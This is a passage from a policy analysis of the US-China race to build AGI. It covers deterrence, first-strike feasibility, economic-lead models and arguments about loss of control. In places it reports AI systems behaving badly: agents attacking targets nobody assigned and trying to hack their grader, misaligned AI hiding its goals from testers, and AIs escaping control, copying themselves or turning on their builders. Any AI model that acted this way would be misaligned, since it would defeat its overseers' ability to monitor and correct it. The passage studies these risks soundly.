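In one of Sytsma's examples, *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, and *s* and *m* are both 0.2. The lead grows because *βρ* is 0.81 and *sm* is only 0.04. In another, *β* is 0.05, *ρ* is 0.1, and *s* and *m* are both 0.25. The follower catches up because *βρ* is only 0.005 and *sm* is about 0.06. In an intelligence explosion, better AI produces still better AI, which makes *s* negative, so the lead grows whatever the other values are.

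If hardware is scarce, the leader can still pull away by spending its extra income on chips and data centers. When investment responds quickly, the condition for a lasting lead becomes

*βμ* > *s*(*h* − *μ*)

where *μ* is how strongly extra income increases hardware and *h* is how fast the hardware gap would otherwise close.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the values at random from wide ranges. The two economies converged in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those runs included an intelligence explosion. In the remaining runs, the lead grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was about 30% richer on average.

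As Sytsma points out, these shares are not forecasts. They depend heavily on the ranges used. The rate at which a gap in quality grows by itself could be anything from −0.3 to 0.5 a year, so about five-eighths of the runs had a positive rate, which means an intelligence explosion. The lead grows in all of those. The runs that converged therefore all came from the other three-eighths, more than half of which converged. So someone who accepts Sytsma's other assumptions but thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely should expect the follower to catch up more often than not.

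The model also assumes that the follower's rate of catching up stays constant. If the follower tried harder as it fell further behind, the gap could level off, though it might still be very large.

Even with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer than the follower. That is much slower than the military victory Aschenbrenner imagines, and it gives the follower time to respond. Sytsma tested what would happen if the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, then imposed strict controls on the leader's access to chips and other supplies. The strongest controls prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Sytsma does not claim that a country with such an economic lead could force others to obey it.

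### From designs to weapons

Even if an AI designs a brilliant weapon, people still have to build it. In RAND's collection of essays with Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of a new way to make drone swarms work. A country would have to build the factories, and its armed forces would have to learn to use the drones. Each step involves thousands of decisions by people with different goals and knowledge. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever country uses AGI to make its defense industry more efficient, which depends on politics and organization as well as on intelligence.

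CNAS similarly argues that to increase national power in general, AGI would have to do useful tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which it might not always do. A country could also build the best model and still lose other AI races. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races between the United States and China, including those to bring AI into national security organizations and the economy.

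Mazarr adds that AI will probably improve unevenly. Superhuman programming might arrive years before superhuman biology or strategy, because biology and strategy involve so many interacting causes. If so, there may be no single moment when one country is ahead in everything.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks the industrial bottleneck is weaker than it looks. He argues that AI has been improving at about the same rate in different fields, and that much of the cost of missiles and satellites comes from office work. At two American rocket companies, research and development made up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. Star trackers, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though their parts may cost only a few thousand. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of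 military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, even without better robots.

His figures don't support a tenfold reduction in costs. If AI made research, administration and sales free, the two companies would still have 31% to 51% of their current costs, so their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to eliminate most of the cost of production. Some of that is office work too, but some is welding, assembly and raw materials.

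### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* puts "wonder weapons" first on its list of dangers. Its example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot respond with a cyberattack. That would be an enormous advantage, but the victim might still have nuclear missiles. To dominate a nuclear power, a country would need to destroy the other side's weapons before launch, stop them in flight, or do some of both.

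Pimpale lists what a successful first strike would require:

- It has to arrive before the other side can launch on warning, or disable the warning system.
- It has to find and destroy every nuclear submarine within minutes.
- It has to find and destroy mobile launchers.
- It has to hit hardened silos almost directly.
- Missile defenses have to stop whatever survives.
- The attacker's leaders have to be willing to use nuclear weapons.

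Pimpale argues that meeting these requirements is physically possible but has always been too expensive. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers might find submarines down to about 200 meters in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. The radar satellites could also track mobile launchers. Tens of thousands of interceptors placed in orbit beforehand could shoot down the surviving missiles.

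Fearon doubts that any amount of intelligence could make such an attack reliable. Thousands of sensors, missiles and programs would have to work together the first time, because nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions.

Destroying every missile in an arsenal is hard even when each strike is very likely to succeed. Suppose a country has 100 launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying any one of them. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If missile defenses also stopped 90% of the surviving missiles, the attacker would still face about a 10% chance of losing at least one city.

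Real arsenals are harder to destroy than this one, because a single submarine can carry hundreds of warheads. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but one error in the software that tracks submarines could cause the attacker to miss several. The attacker would not know that its chance was 99%, because even if an AI produced that estimate, it would have no real attacks to check it against.

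The defender can also make the attacker's problem harder. Fearon suggests using decoys, isolating command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and finding new hiding places. A country could put some of its submarines in a large lake, where enemy ships couldn't hunt them. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered by torpedo or already smuggled into a city. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses.

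Pimpale argues that the defender would go broke. He imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million, so adding missiles is cheaper than stopping them. AI could reverse this if the attacker alone had it. In his example the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, but that is a hundredfold reduction, and he forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold reduction would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile. That could still be enough if the first strike had destroyed most of the missiles, but it wouldn't make defense cheaper than attack. The comparison also leaves out smuggled bombs and torpedoes, which interceptors in orbit can't stop.

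Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable every other country's nuclear weapons at once without suffering unacceptable damage. An American attack that disarmed China but left Russia's arsenal intact would not qualify.

Fearon's argument is more convincing for a country that has a large nuclear arsenal and time to adapt, while Pimpale's is more convincing for a country that has a small arsenal or doesn't notice how far behind it is. Fearon also admits he does not know what a country could do if AI could control the minds of the people who command nuclear weapons.

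### What could the leader win anyway?

Even if nuclear deterrence survived, the first country to build AGI would have a lot to gain. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own destruction over Ukraine. A country with AGI might therefore win wars in places its rivals don't consider vital. If the United States lost the race, it might be unable to stop China from expanding in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

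Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much weaker. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and the United States has failed to coerce it into giving them up. By the same reasoning, even the hundredfold lead in Sytsma's model might not let a country impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival.

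Taiwan is a harder case, since both the United States and China care about it a lot. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the region early in a war. Fearon guesses that AGI would favor the defender once both sides had it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground. But that wouldn't help Taiwan much if only China had AGI when the war began.

### Would rivals wait, and would the leader strike?

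The projects Pimpale describes would take years, and rivals could see many of them, including tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A country that saw the interceptors going up could build more weapons, sabotage the leading country's AI program or threaten war. Pimpale thinks sabotage would work only if it came early, before the leading country had trained the AIs it needed. He also doubts that a treaty would help, because the leading country would have little reason to give up its advantage.

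Goldstein and Salib suggest that a country afraid of losing its deterrent could let more officers launch nuclear weapons, or build a "dead hand" that would launch them automatically unless somebody kept canceling the order. These measures would discourage a disarming strike but make accidental nuclear war more likely.

None of this requires AGI to be decisive. Karl Mueller, in the same RAND collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because fast competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's proposal would also require rivals to be open about their progress when secrecy was most valuable to them.

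The leading country might also decide not to attack. Truman did not use the American nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, and Fearon thinks few leaders would consider a first strike worth the risk. Pimpale replies that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could reduce the death toll from tens of millions to tens of thousands, a toll within the range of wars that countries have been willing to start. He also thinks the leading country could get much of what it wanted just by threatening to attack.

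However, threats may achieve less than expected, because disarming a country is much easier than governing it. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that powerful states often struggle to turn military strength into the political results they want, and that AGI would not remove the obstacles.

### Making second place survivable

Frelinger and Mueller start from the danger that countries will race to build AGI because they expect the winner to have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their AGI Rideout strategy, published through RAND in April 2026, is meant to help the United States avoid disaster whoever gets there first, rather than to win the race or slow AI down.

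The strategy mainly calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple in an attack and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. Frelinger and Mueller drew on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. In Mazarr's account, peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless. His own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, also calls for better intelligence about China's progress and for continued U.S. investment in AI so that the country does not fall far behind.

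*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience is also a way to compete, and that countries should try to gain the most from AI over the long run, after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that reached AGI first but suffered repeated disasters could end up behind a more careful rival.

In RAND's model of the race, a successful Rideout strategy would raise *B*, the payoff for coming second, which could weaken the case for racing. In the winner-takes-all example, *B* was only 5, and the gain from racing against a cautious rival was 24, more than the added danger of 20. If *B* rose above 25, the gain would fall below 20, and a country that trusted its rival to be cautious would do better to hold back, even though second place would still be much worse than first.

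The same calculation shows the strategy's limits. China would race anyway unless it believed that it too could survive coming second. If a country's rival were already racing, the country would still want to race, because coming first would be better than coming second. And if superintelligence were as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects, resilience might not raise *B* much.

Rideout may do even less about loss of control. Better cybersecurity would help against a rogue AI as well as a foreign government. But the strategy does not limit how fast companies develop AI, and even a country that could survive China's AGI might be destroyed if its own companies lost control of one they built.

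### Does this weaken the warning about takeover?

People who warn about AI takeover may be reluctant to use these arguments. If they tell officials that AGI would not enable the United States to dominate China, the officials may conclude that AGI could not dominate humanity either. Whether that follows depends on why a country with AGI would fail to dominate its rivals.

| Reason to doubt that a country would win everything | Effect on the warning about AI takeover |
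|---|---|
| Rivals copy or steal the AI | May strengthen it, because more projects could lose control |
| Rivals can retaliate with nuclear weapons | Weakens it very little |
| Weapons and factories take years to build | Weakens it, unless people help the AI build them |
| AI improves slowly, or intelligence gives less power than expected | Weakens it considerably |

Nuclear deterrence works on governments because they have cities and people to lose. An AI that escaped control might care about neither. People could threaten the data centers it ran on, but many of those would be in their own countries, and the AI might have spread copies elsewhere. So someone can agree with everything Fearon says about nuclear weapons and still fear an AI takeover. Fearon takes no position on AIs that pursue their own goals.

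Industrial bottlenecks are a bigger problem for warnings of AI takeover. If a country needs ten years to turn superhuman designs into an army, a hostile AI working alone would probably need at least as long, and people might notice what it was doing. But if people trusted the AI, they might help it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, governments spend two years building robots and weapons for AIs that later turn on them. Bottlenecks would give people more time to discover the danger, but the extra time would help only if they were looking for it.

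Slow progress would weaken both claims, and people who warn of takeover cannot honestly assume slow progress when arguing against racing and an intelligence explosion everywhere else. Mazarr expects gradual progress and doubts that any country will gain absolute dominance, but still expects accidents in which AI systems cause harm on their own, some perhaps very serious.

Fearon argues that racing to build AGI first would make little sense even if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. He thinks no safeguards would then be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

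## How have authors tried to stress loss of control, and does it work?

The case for racing assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence will control it. Fearon doubts this, and several other authors have tried to make readers doubt it too. Some argue that nobody would survive to enjoy a victory, some that the winner would lose power to its own machine, and others that the contest with China and the contest over superintelligence need different policies. The evidence of their effect is mostly individual reactions, and some readers have accepted the warning but still wanted to win.

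### Making the AI the only winner

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an American superintelligence would be as deadly to Americans as a Chinese one. They reason that training can leave an AI with goals its developers never intended, and that a system much smarter than people, with goals that don't include them, would have no reason to keep them alive and could easily defeat them.

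A defense planner who accepts that the winner would lose control of its AI has nothing to gain by racing. *AI 2027* still leaves something to gain, because its slowdown ending is an American victory. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, by Max Harms, calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

The weakness of the approach is that it needs readers to be almost certain. Suppose a government is sure that its rival will build superintelligence if it doesn't. It gives a score of 100 to a superintelligence that it controls, 20 to one that its rival controls, and −400 to one that nobody controls. If *L* is the chance of losing control, and is the same for both countries, the advantage of building first is

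[100(1 − *L*) − 400*L*] − [20(1 − *L*) − 400*L*] = 80(1 − *L*)

The disaster is equally likely whoever builds the system, so it doesn't favor either choice. Building first is better by 72 points if *L* is 10% and by 8 points if *L* is 90%, and the advantage disappears only at 100%. A reader who finds the book 90% convincing and sees no way to stop China should therefore still race.

The answer changes if both countries can reliably stop. Suppose the government gives a score of 60 to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. Building it is worth 100 − 500*L*, so stopping is better once *L* exceeds 8%. The scores are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the conclusion depends on whether the reader believes a rival can be stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban enforced by governments, which makes their argument much less dependent on certainty about loss of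 control. The argument is weaker for readers who remember their book's title but forget the ban.

Strong claims are also easy to dismiss. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end times. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. But Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably prefer a reader who dismisses the whole subject to one who believes in superintelligence's power but not in the loss of control, because the first reader is unlikely to demand a race to build it.

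### A machine that takes power from its builder

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, makes an argument better suited to people who think about power. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that superintelligence would "absorb power, not grant it", so a country that built one to dominate its rivals would end up with less power than it started with.

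Aguirre says meaningful human control requires that people can understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that they could not do this with a superintelligence, partly because control is a contest and the superintelligence would be faster and better at strategy. He also thinks alignment would not be enough to keep people in charge of a system that thinks so much faster than they do. If an AI staff worked 100 times faster than people, a president who took a two-day weekend would return to more than six months of decisions.

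Military officers already know that a general who can't understand reports, countermand orders or dismiss subordinates is not in command of an army, whatever their rank. Officials can use Aguirre's conditions to check whether the people running an AI program have these abilities, without first deciding whether the AI is malicious.

A government might still accept an aligned superintelligence that it couldn't supervise. Patients often benefit from surgery even though they can't follow what the surgeon is doing. An official who mainly wanted to avoid Chinese domination might be satisfied with an AI that reliably favored the United States, even if no American could check its decisions.

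Aguirre's conclusion is about superintelligence, so a government could plan to race most of the way there, defeat its rivals with a weaker system and then stop. In an intelligence explosion, it would have to stop at exactly the right moment while rivals were still trying to catch up. Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic's Jack Clark, discussed Aguirre's argument in 2025, and Anthropic went on building more powerful systems.

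### Beall's two races

In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to AI researchers and policymakers, former Pentagon official Mark Beall (2025) describes two races. The first is the familiar competition with China for economic and military supremacy. The second is the race to AGI or superintelligence, in which he thinks humanity is competing against its own creations. He wants the United States to "dominate the first without triggering disaster in the second", which offers national security readers a way to compete with China without treating superintelligence as the goal.

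For the first race, Beall recommends tighter export controls, better missile defense and much faster adoption of AI by the military. For the second, which he says countries can only survive, not win, he wants the government to spend as much on alignment research as it spent on the Manhattan Project, and to negotiate an AGI treaty with China. An official who has long worried about China can accept all of this and still think the worry was justified.

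Beall also rejects the view that warning officials is too dangerous. He recalls that many people concerned about AI thought it was an information hazard to talk to Washington about AGI. He believes their silence is one reason officials were unprepared.

But both races use the same chips, power plants and companies. A data center built to help the military analyze intelligence could also train a superintelligence, and Beall doesn't say how capable a system would have to be to belong to the second race. Without a threshold, any step towards superintelligence could count as part of the competition with China.

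Beall himself doesn't keep the two races separate. He warns that AGI could bring a "decisive and potentially permanent strategic advantage", calls for more electricity to power AGI, and says a "Manhattan-scale project" may become necessary. He ends by defending American leadership in AGI. The short summary published with the talk doesn't mention the two races and includes the warning that America "risks losing AGI leadership to authoritarian control". Someone who read only the summary could easily take it for an argument for racing.

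### Attacking the hope of a democratic victory

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority, then offer other countries a share of the benefits. This resembles Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and make a deal afterwards.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied the same year in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argues that the strategy is against American national security interests "irrespective of one's ethical or geopolitical preferences". He reasons that the democracies would be racing towards their own destruction, because nobody knows how to control the AGI they would be racing to build. Hawkish readers can accept this argument without trusting China or thinking less of democracy.

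This argument is well chosen, because an official can reject every argument about global cooperation and still want the United States to survive. But it will not persuade someone who expects a lead to provide enough time to solve the control problem. Amodei already agreed that AI was dangerous, but disagreed with Tegmark about whether a careful developer could manage the danger.

Tegmark later divided people in AI safety into two camps, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely". *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, an EA Forum post, applies his division to effective altruism, a movement that funds a lot of AI safety research, and concludes with dismay that most of the movement's money, power and influence is in the racing camp. If this one person's impression is accurate, Tegmark has yet to convince many people who already take loss of control seriously, and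 defense officials are probably harder to convince.

### From AI 2027 to AI 2040

Kokotajlo and colleagues anticipated one version of the charge that *AI 2027* could encourage a race. In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, they deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and write that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Readers can still use a forecast in ways its writers did not intend.

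The AI 2027 team replied publicly to critics a few weeks after publication, discussing tariffs, benchmarks, bottlenecks in research and whether Agent-4 would have let its developers catch it. None of the replies addressed whether the scenario might encourage a race, and two could have made racing more attractive. Some readers doubted that the United States would beat China, and the team promised a longer article arguing that it would. Others objected that several American companies would be close together, and the team answered that the intelligence explosion would turn even a small lead in time into a big gap in capability. Both replies were about the scenario's accuracy, but an official could conclude from them that a small lead is decisive and that America has one.

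The team's bigger response was *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it published in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Without its agreement between the United States and China, superintelligence would have arrived ten years earlier, in 2030. In the story, American presidential candidates in 2028 debate five plans, which Kokotajlo explained in an August interview with Lawfare:

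- **Plan D:** race to superintelligence as fast as possible.
- **Plan C:** slow down for safety, but only by a few months, so that the United States stays ahead of China.
- **Plan B:** slow down, and also hold China back with export controls, sabotage or even military strikes.
- **Plan A:** agree with China on a slowdown that both countries can verify.
- **Plan S:** shut down the development of more powerful AI.

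As thezvi notes, Plan C is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*. In the new scenario, Plan C is one of the options the team advises against, and the happy ending comes from an agreement instead of an American victory.

Plan A also has an answer for officials who think China would cheat. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centers that both can inspect. The team thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips, and calculates that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Companies would have to publish their research and training methods, but customers' conversations would stay private. If the deal collapsed, each country could use built-in switches to destroy the new data centers, so neither could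 race with the computing power built up under the deal.

The example with invented scores is meant to persuade readers that they need only be 8% worried about loss of control, not 100%. But the argument still depends on some worry. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, says China might accept because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. By the same logic, the United States would be giving up its lead, and an American official confident of controlling superintelligence would have little reason to agree.

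### Should the warning accept that there is a race?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique drafts of *AI 2040*, thinks the team is unintentionally reinforcing a harmful story about a race with China. He would rather challenge the premise and tell policymakers that this race is unlike most, because they would lose control of the AI and nobody would win.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team uses the language of a race because policymakers in Washington already think that way, and the team wants to "meet them where they are". He also said of Ngo's criticism, "maybe he's right about that". His co-author Thomas Larsen gives much the same defense. thezvi agrees, and predicts that most readers would dismiss a scenario that played down the rivalry.

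The race story may not have spread far among politicians. One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that most politicians see AI and China as completely separate issues, and would connect them only after accepting that there is a race to superintelligence. A scenario that starts from the race doesn't build on what those politicians already believe, but it may introduce them to the idea.

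Kokotajlo has also reconsidered a choice he made in *AI 2040*, where the United States does little of importance until it has a deal with China. He told Lawfare he might regret this, because hawks already say that America can't regulate its companies until China does the same. He now thinks the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he added that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. That weakens the usual objection to acting alone, although China could still close the remaining gap while America waited.

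Kokotajlo also told Rodriguez that AI, unlike a nuclear arsenal, would more likely than not turn on its owner under current conditions. And a president can't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, but a superintelligence would be useful for that. The second point could persuade officials who trust the engineers but not one another.

Most people will see only a short version of an argument, however carefully a team frames it. thezvi predicts that people will discuss five points from *AI 2040*: slow down, make a deal with China, monitor computing power, be ready to destroy it, and expect rapid change anyway. The list omits loss of control, which Kokotajlo ranks first among the dangers. An American reader who doesn't hear about that danger may see a proposal to give up a lead for no obvious reason.

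The team doesn't expect to win this argument easily, and puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the team's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending the right thing to people who probably won't listen.

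### Amodei presses both messages

Anthropic has warned about AI and about China for years, with the emphasis depending on the occasion. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for the company and said he most wanted senators to remember that access to advanced chips was the main controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei published a 38-page essay the next month warning of civilization-level damage from superhuman AI.

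Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, combines the two concerns and asks the industry to slow down. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

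He proposes that companies first let outside evaluators work in-house with access similar to that of employees. Democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, they would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

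Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. If they slowed further, China could pull ahead, and Amodei expects Chinese developers to take alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. In November, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legal speed limits to prevent fully automated AI research, but he rejected a complete pause and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

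Amodei's position shows how fear of losing control can become a reason to stay ahead. In the earlier example, both countries had the same risk of losing control, and when that risk was 10%, building first was better by 72 points. If the risk is instead 10% for the United States and 30% for China, an American superintelligence is worth 50 points and a Chinese one −106, so building first is better by 156 points. Letting China go first would be better only if racing raised America's own risk above about 41%.

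This argument works only if America really is more careful and would stay that way in a race. A Chinese official who thought American companies were reckless could use the same reasoning to conclude that China should win. The argument also assumes that someone will build the system. Both countries stopping, which scored 60 earlier, would still be better than an American superintelligence, which scored 50.

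Readers have drawn different lessons from Amodei. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, responded to the first essay by appealing to the AI race. He thought Amodei would give too much to China, and he endorsed Trump's slogan about whoever wins AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition makes AI more dangerous but thought Amodei already had too much power. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he didn't want the industry to regulate itself.

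RAND researchers have tried to combine the concerns without making one country's victory the goal. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people need a way to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and that countries can't build this without enough stability between rivals. In their argument, international security matters because it gives people time and room to deal with AI. This argument is less vivid than a story about Chinese drones, which may limit its audience.

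### Can an uncontrollable AI be a national asset?

Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's first essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he turns to China he assumes that AI will obey governments. Bauschard asks why anyone should expect the United States to control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

A reasonable reply is that nobody knows whether control will succeed, so a government can fear both that a rival's AI will escape and that it won't. Amodei is careful to separate these outcomes in a sentence about China that Bauschard quotes. He writes that Chinese projects will run alignment risks, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily. He doesn't claim that the same AI would be both out of control and obedient.

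An AI program could also be a national asset this year and a serious danger after a few more rounds of improvement. Its current AI might be dependable enough to fly drones or find weaknesses in software and still have successors that nobody can control. Kokotajlo describes the plan for an intelligence explosion as a chain of trust, in which each generation of AI aligns the next. If each generation has a 95% chance of being aligned when the one before it was, the chance that the chain is unbroken after ten generations is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% per generation, it is about 90%.

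Bauschard's objection is still a good one against plans that count on obedience, because a country is not secure if its defense depends on a superintelligence with a 40% chance of turning on it. The reply also depends on how much time researchers need. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a big difference. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that solving alignment would probably take more than a year and that he wasn't sure even a decade would be enough. A smart, misaligned AI might hide its goals, so researchers could not rely on testing to find every failure.

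Even the one- or two-year slowdown that Amodei thinks safety requires is hard to reconcile with his rule that the United States should stay ahead of China. Kokotajlo puts the American lead at about six months, so the United States could slow down by only about that much before losing it. A longer slowdown would require the United States to widen its lead, which is one purpose of the export controls Amodei supports, or China to slow down as well.

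### Have these techniques changed anyone's mind?

Kokotajlo and Ngo disagree about how readers respond to talk of a race, and Kokotajlo offered Lawfare no data that could settle the question. A survey experiment might settle it by having some people read only the race ending of *AI 2027* and others read both endings. If the second group favored racing more, that would suggest the American victory in the other ending was undermining the warning.

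The individual cases don't favor any one technique. Zweibelson drew on Yudkowsky and Soares and still wanted the free world to win the AGI race. After reading what was almost certainly *AI 2027*, Vance gave an undecided answer about a pause. The EA Forum post about Tegmark's camps says its author has yet to see a convincing rebuttal of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but someone posting about AI safety on that forum already took the danger seriously.

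Some critics think the warnings have backfired. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that people who tried to slow AGI down by saying it was close have only sped it up. His claim is hard to test, because AI companies had their own reasons to promote the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes them promoting it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

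Events seem to have been more persuasive than any of the texts. Amodei says he changed his mind because of faster progress and the OpenAI incident, though he still aims to stay ahead of China. After the same incident, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate for Plan D, the all-out race, from 30% to 20% and raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18%. He was also encouraged when 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI down. They signed it after *AI 2040* came out, but the incident happened around the same time, so it is hard to know how much the scenario contributed.

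Kokotajlo wants policymakers to play through their plans for superintelligence as seriously as armed forces play war games. His example is a Japanese war game held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The player commanding the American fleet waited to the north and wrecked the Japanese force, but the planners set the result aside because they assumed the Americans didn't know the Japanese were coming.

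## Have governments raced or restrained AI since these scenarios appeared?

Governments have done some of each. Between mid-2024 and December 2026, the US government set out to beat China in AI, but it never adopted the crash program for AGI that the US-China commission recommended in November 2024. In 2026 it also began talking to China about the risks of AI.

Journalists use "racing" to describe many different policies. General AI competition includes building data centers, exporting software, and getting AI into factories and armies. Pursuing AGI or superintelligence means trying to reach that threshold first, and this policy follows most directly from a belief in decisive advantage. Restraint means limiting what developers build or release, or negotiating with rivals about such limits.

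| Date | Step | Kind of policy |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | General competition, with some safety research |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | General competition, through AI for science |
| December 2025 | US defense authorization act | General competition, plus planning for AGI |
| January 2026 | Pentagon AI strategy | General competition |
| May 2026 | US-China protocol on powerful models | Restraint, announced |
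| September 2026 | US-China dialogue and incident channel | Restraint, agreed |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" from the Trump-Xi meeting | Restraint, without details |
| November 2026 | Britain's Manchester Compact | Restraint, proposed |
| December 2026 | Frontier AI bills in Congress | Restraint, proposed |

### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares this to the space race. It says the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It does not use the terms "AGI", "superintelligence" or "loss of control", and it cites no AI scenario.

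Most of the plan would help American companies build and sell AI. It proposes faster permits and federal land for data centers, and less regulation. It would also tighten export controls, for instance by checking where advanced chips are and restricting parts for chipmaking machines.

Parts of the plan resemble Aschenbrenner's advice, including its calls for data centers that can withstand attacks by the most capable states, better protection for AI companies against spies and insiders, and more intelligence on foreign AI projects. But the plan also encourages American companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, while Aschenbrenner would accept almost any sacrifice to keep the weights of the best models away from China. Someone who shared his fears could still support releasing weaker models, but the plan doesn't set a level of capability above which companies should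 stop releasing them.

The plan admits that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. It proposes a research program on understanding and controlling AI, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, as well as tests of whether the most capable models could help with cyberattacks or weapons. People who fear an AI takeover would want much of the same research, but the White House's stated reason for it is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense.

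The plan also quotes Vice President Vance, who had almost certainly read *AI 2027* by May 2025. In the quoted remark, made that February, two months before the scenario came out, he said that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The White House was still using this position two months after Vance discussed the scenario with Douthat. This is weak evidence about what he thought by then, because he didn't sign the plan and Trump had ordered it in January. But if *AI 2027* changed his mind, the administration's main statement on AI didn't reflect the change.

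### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump signed an order that sounds much more like the commission's proposal. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

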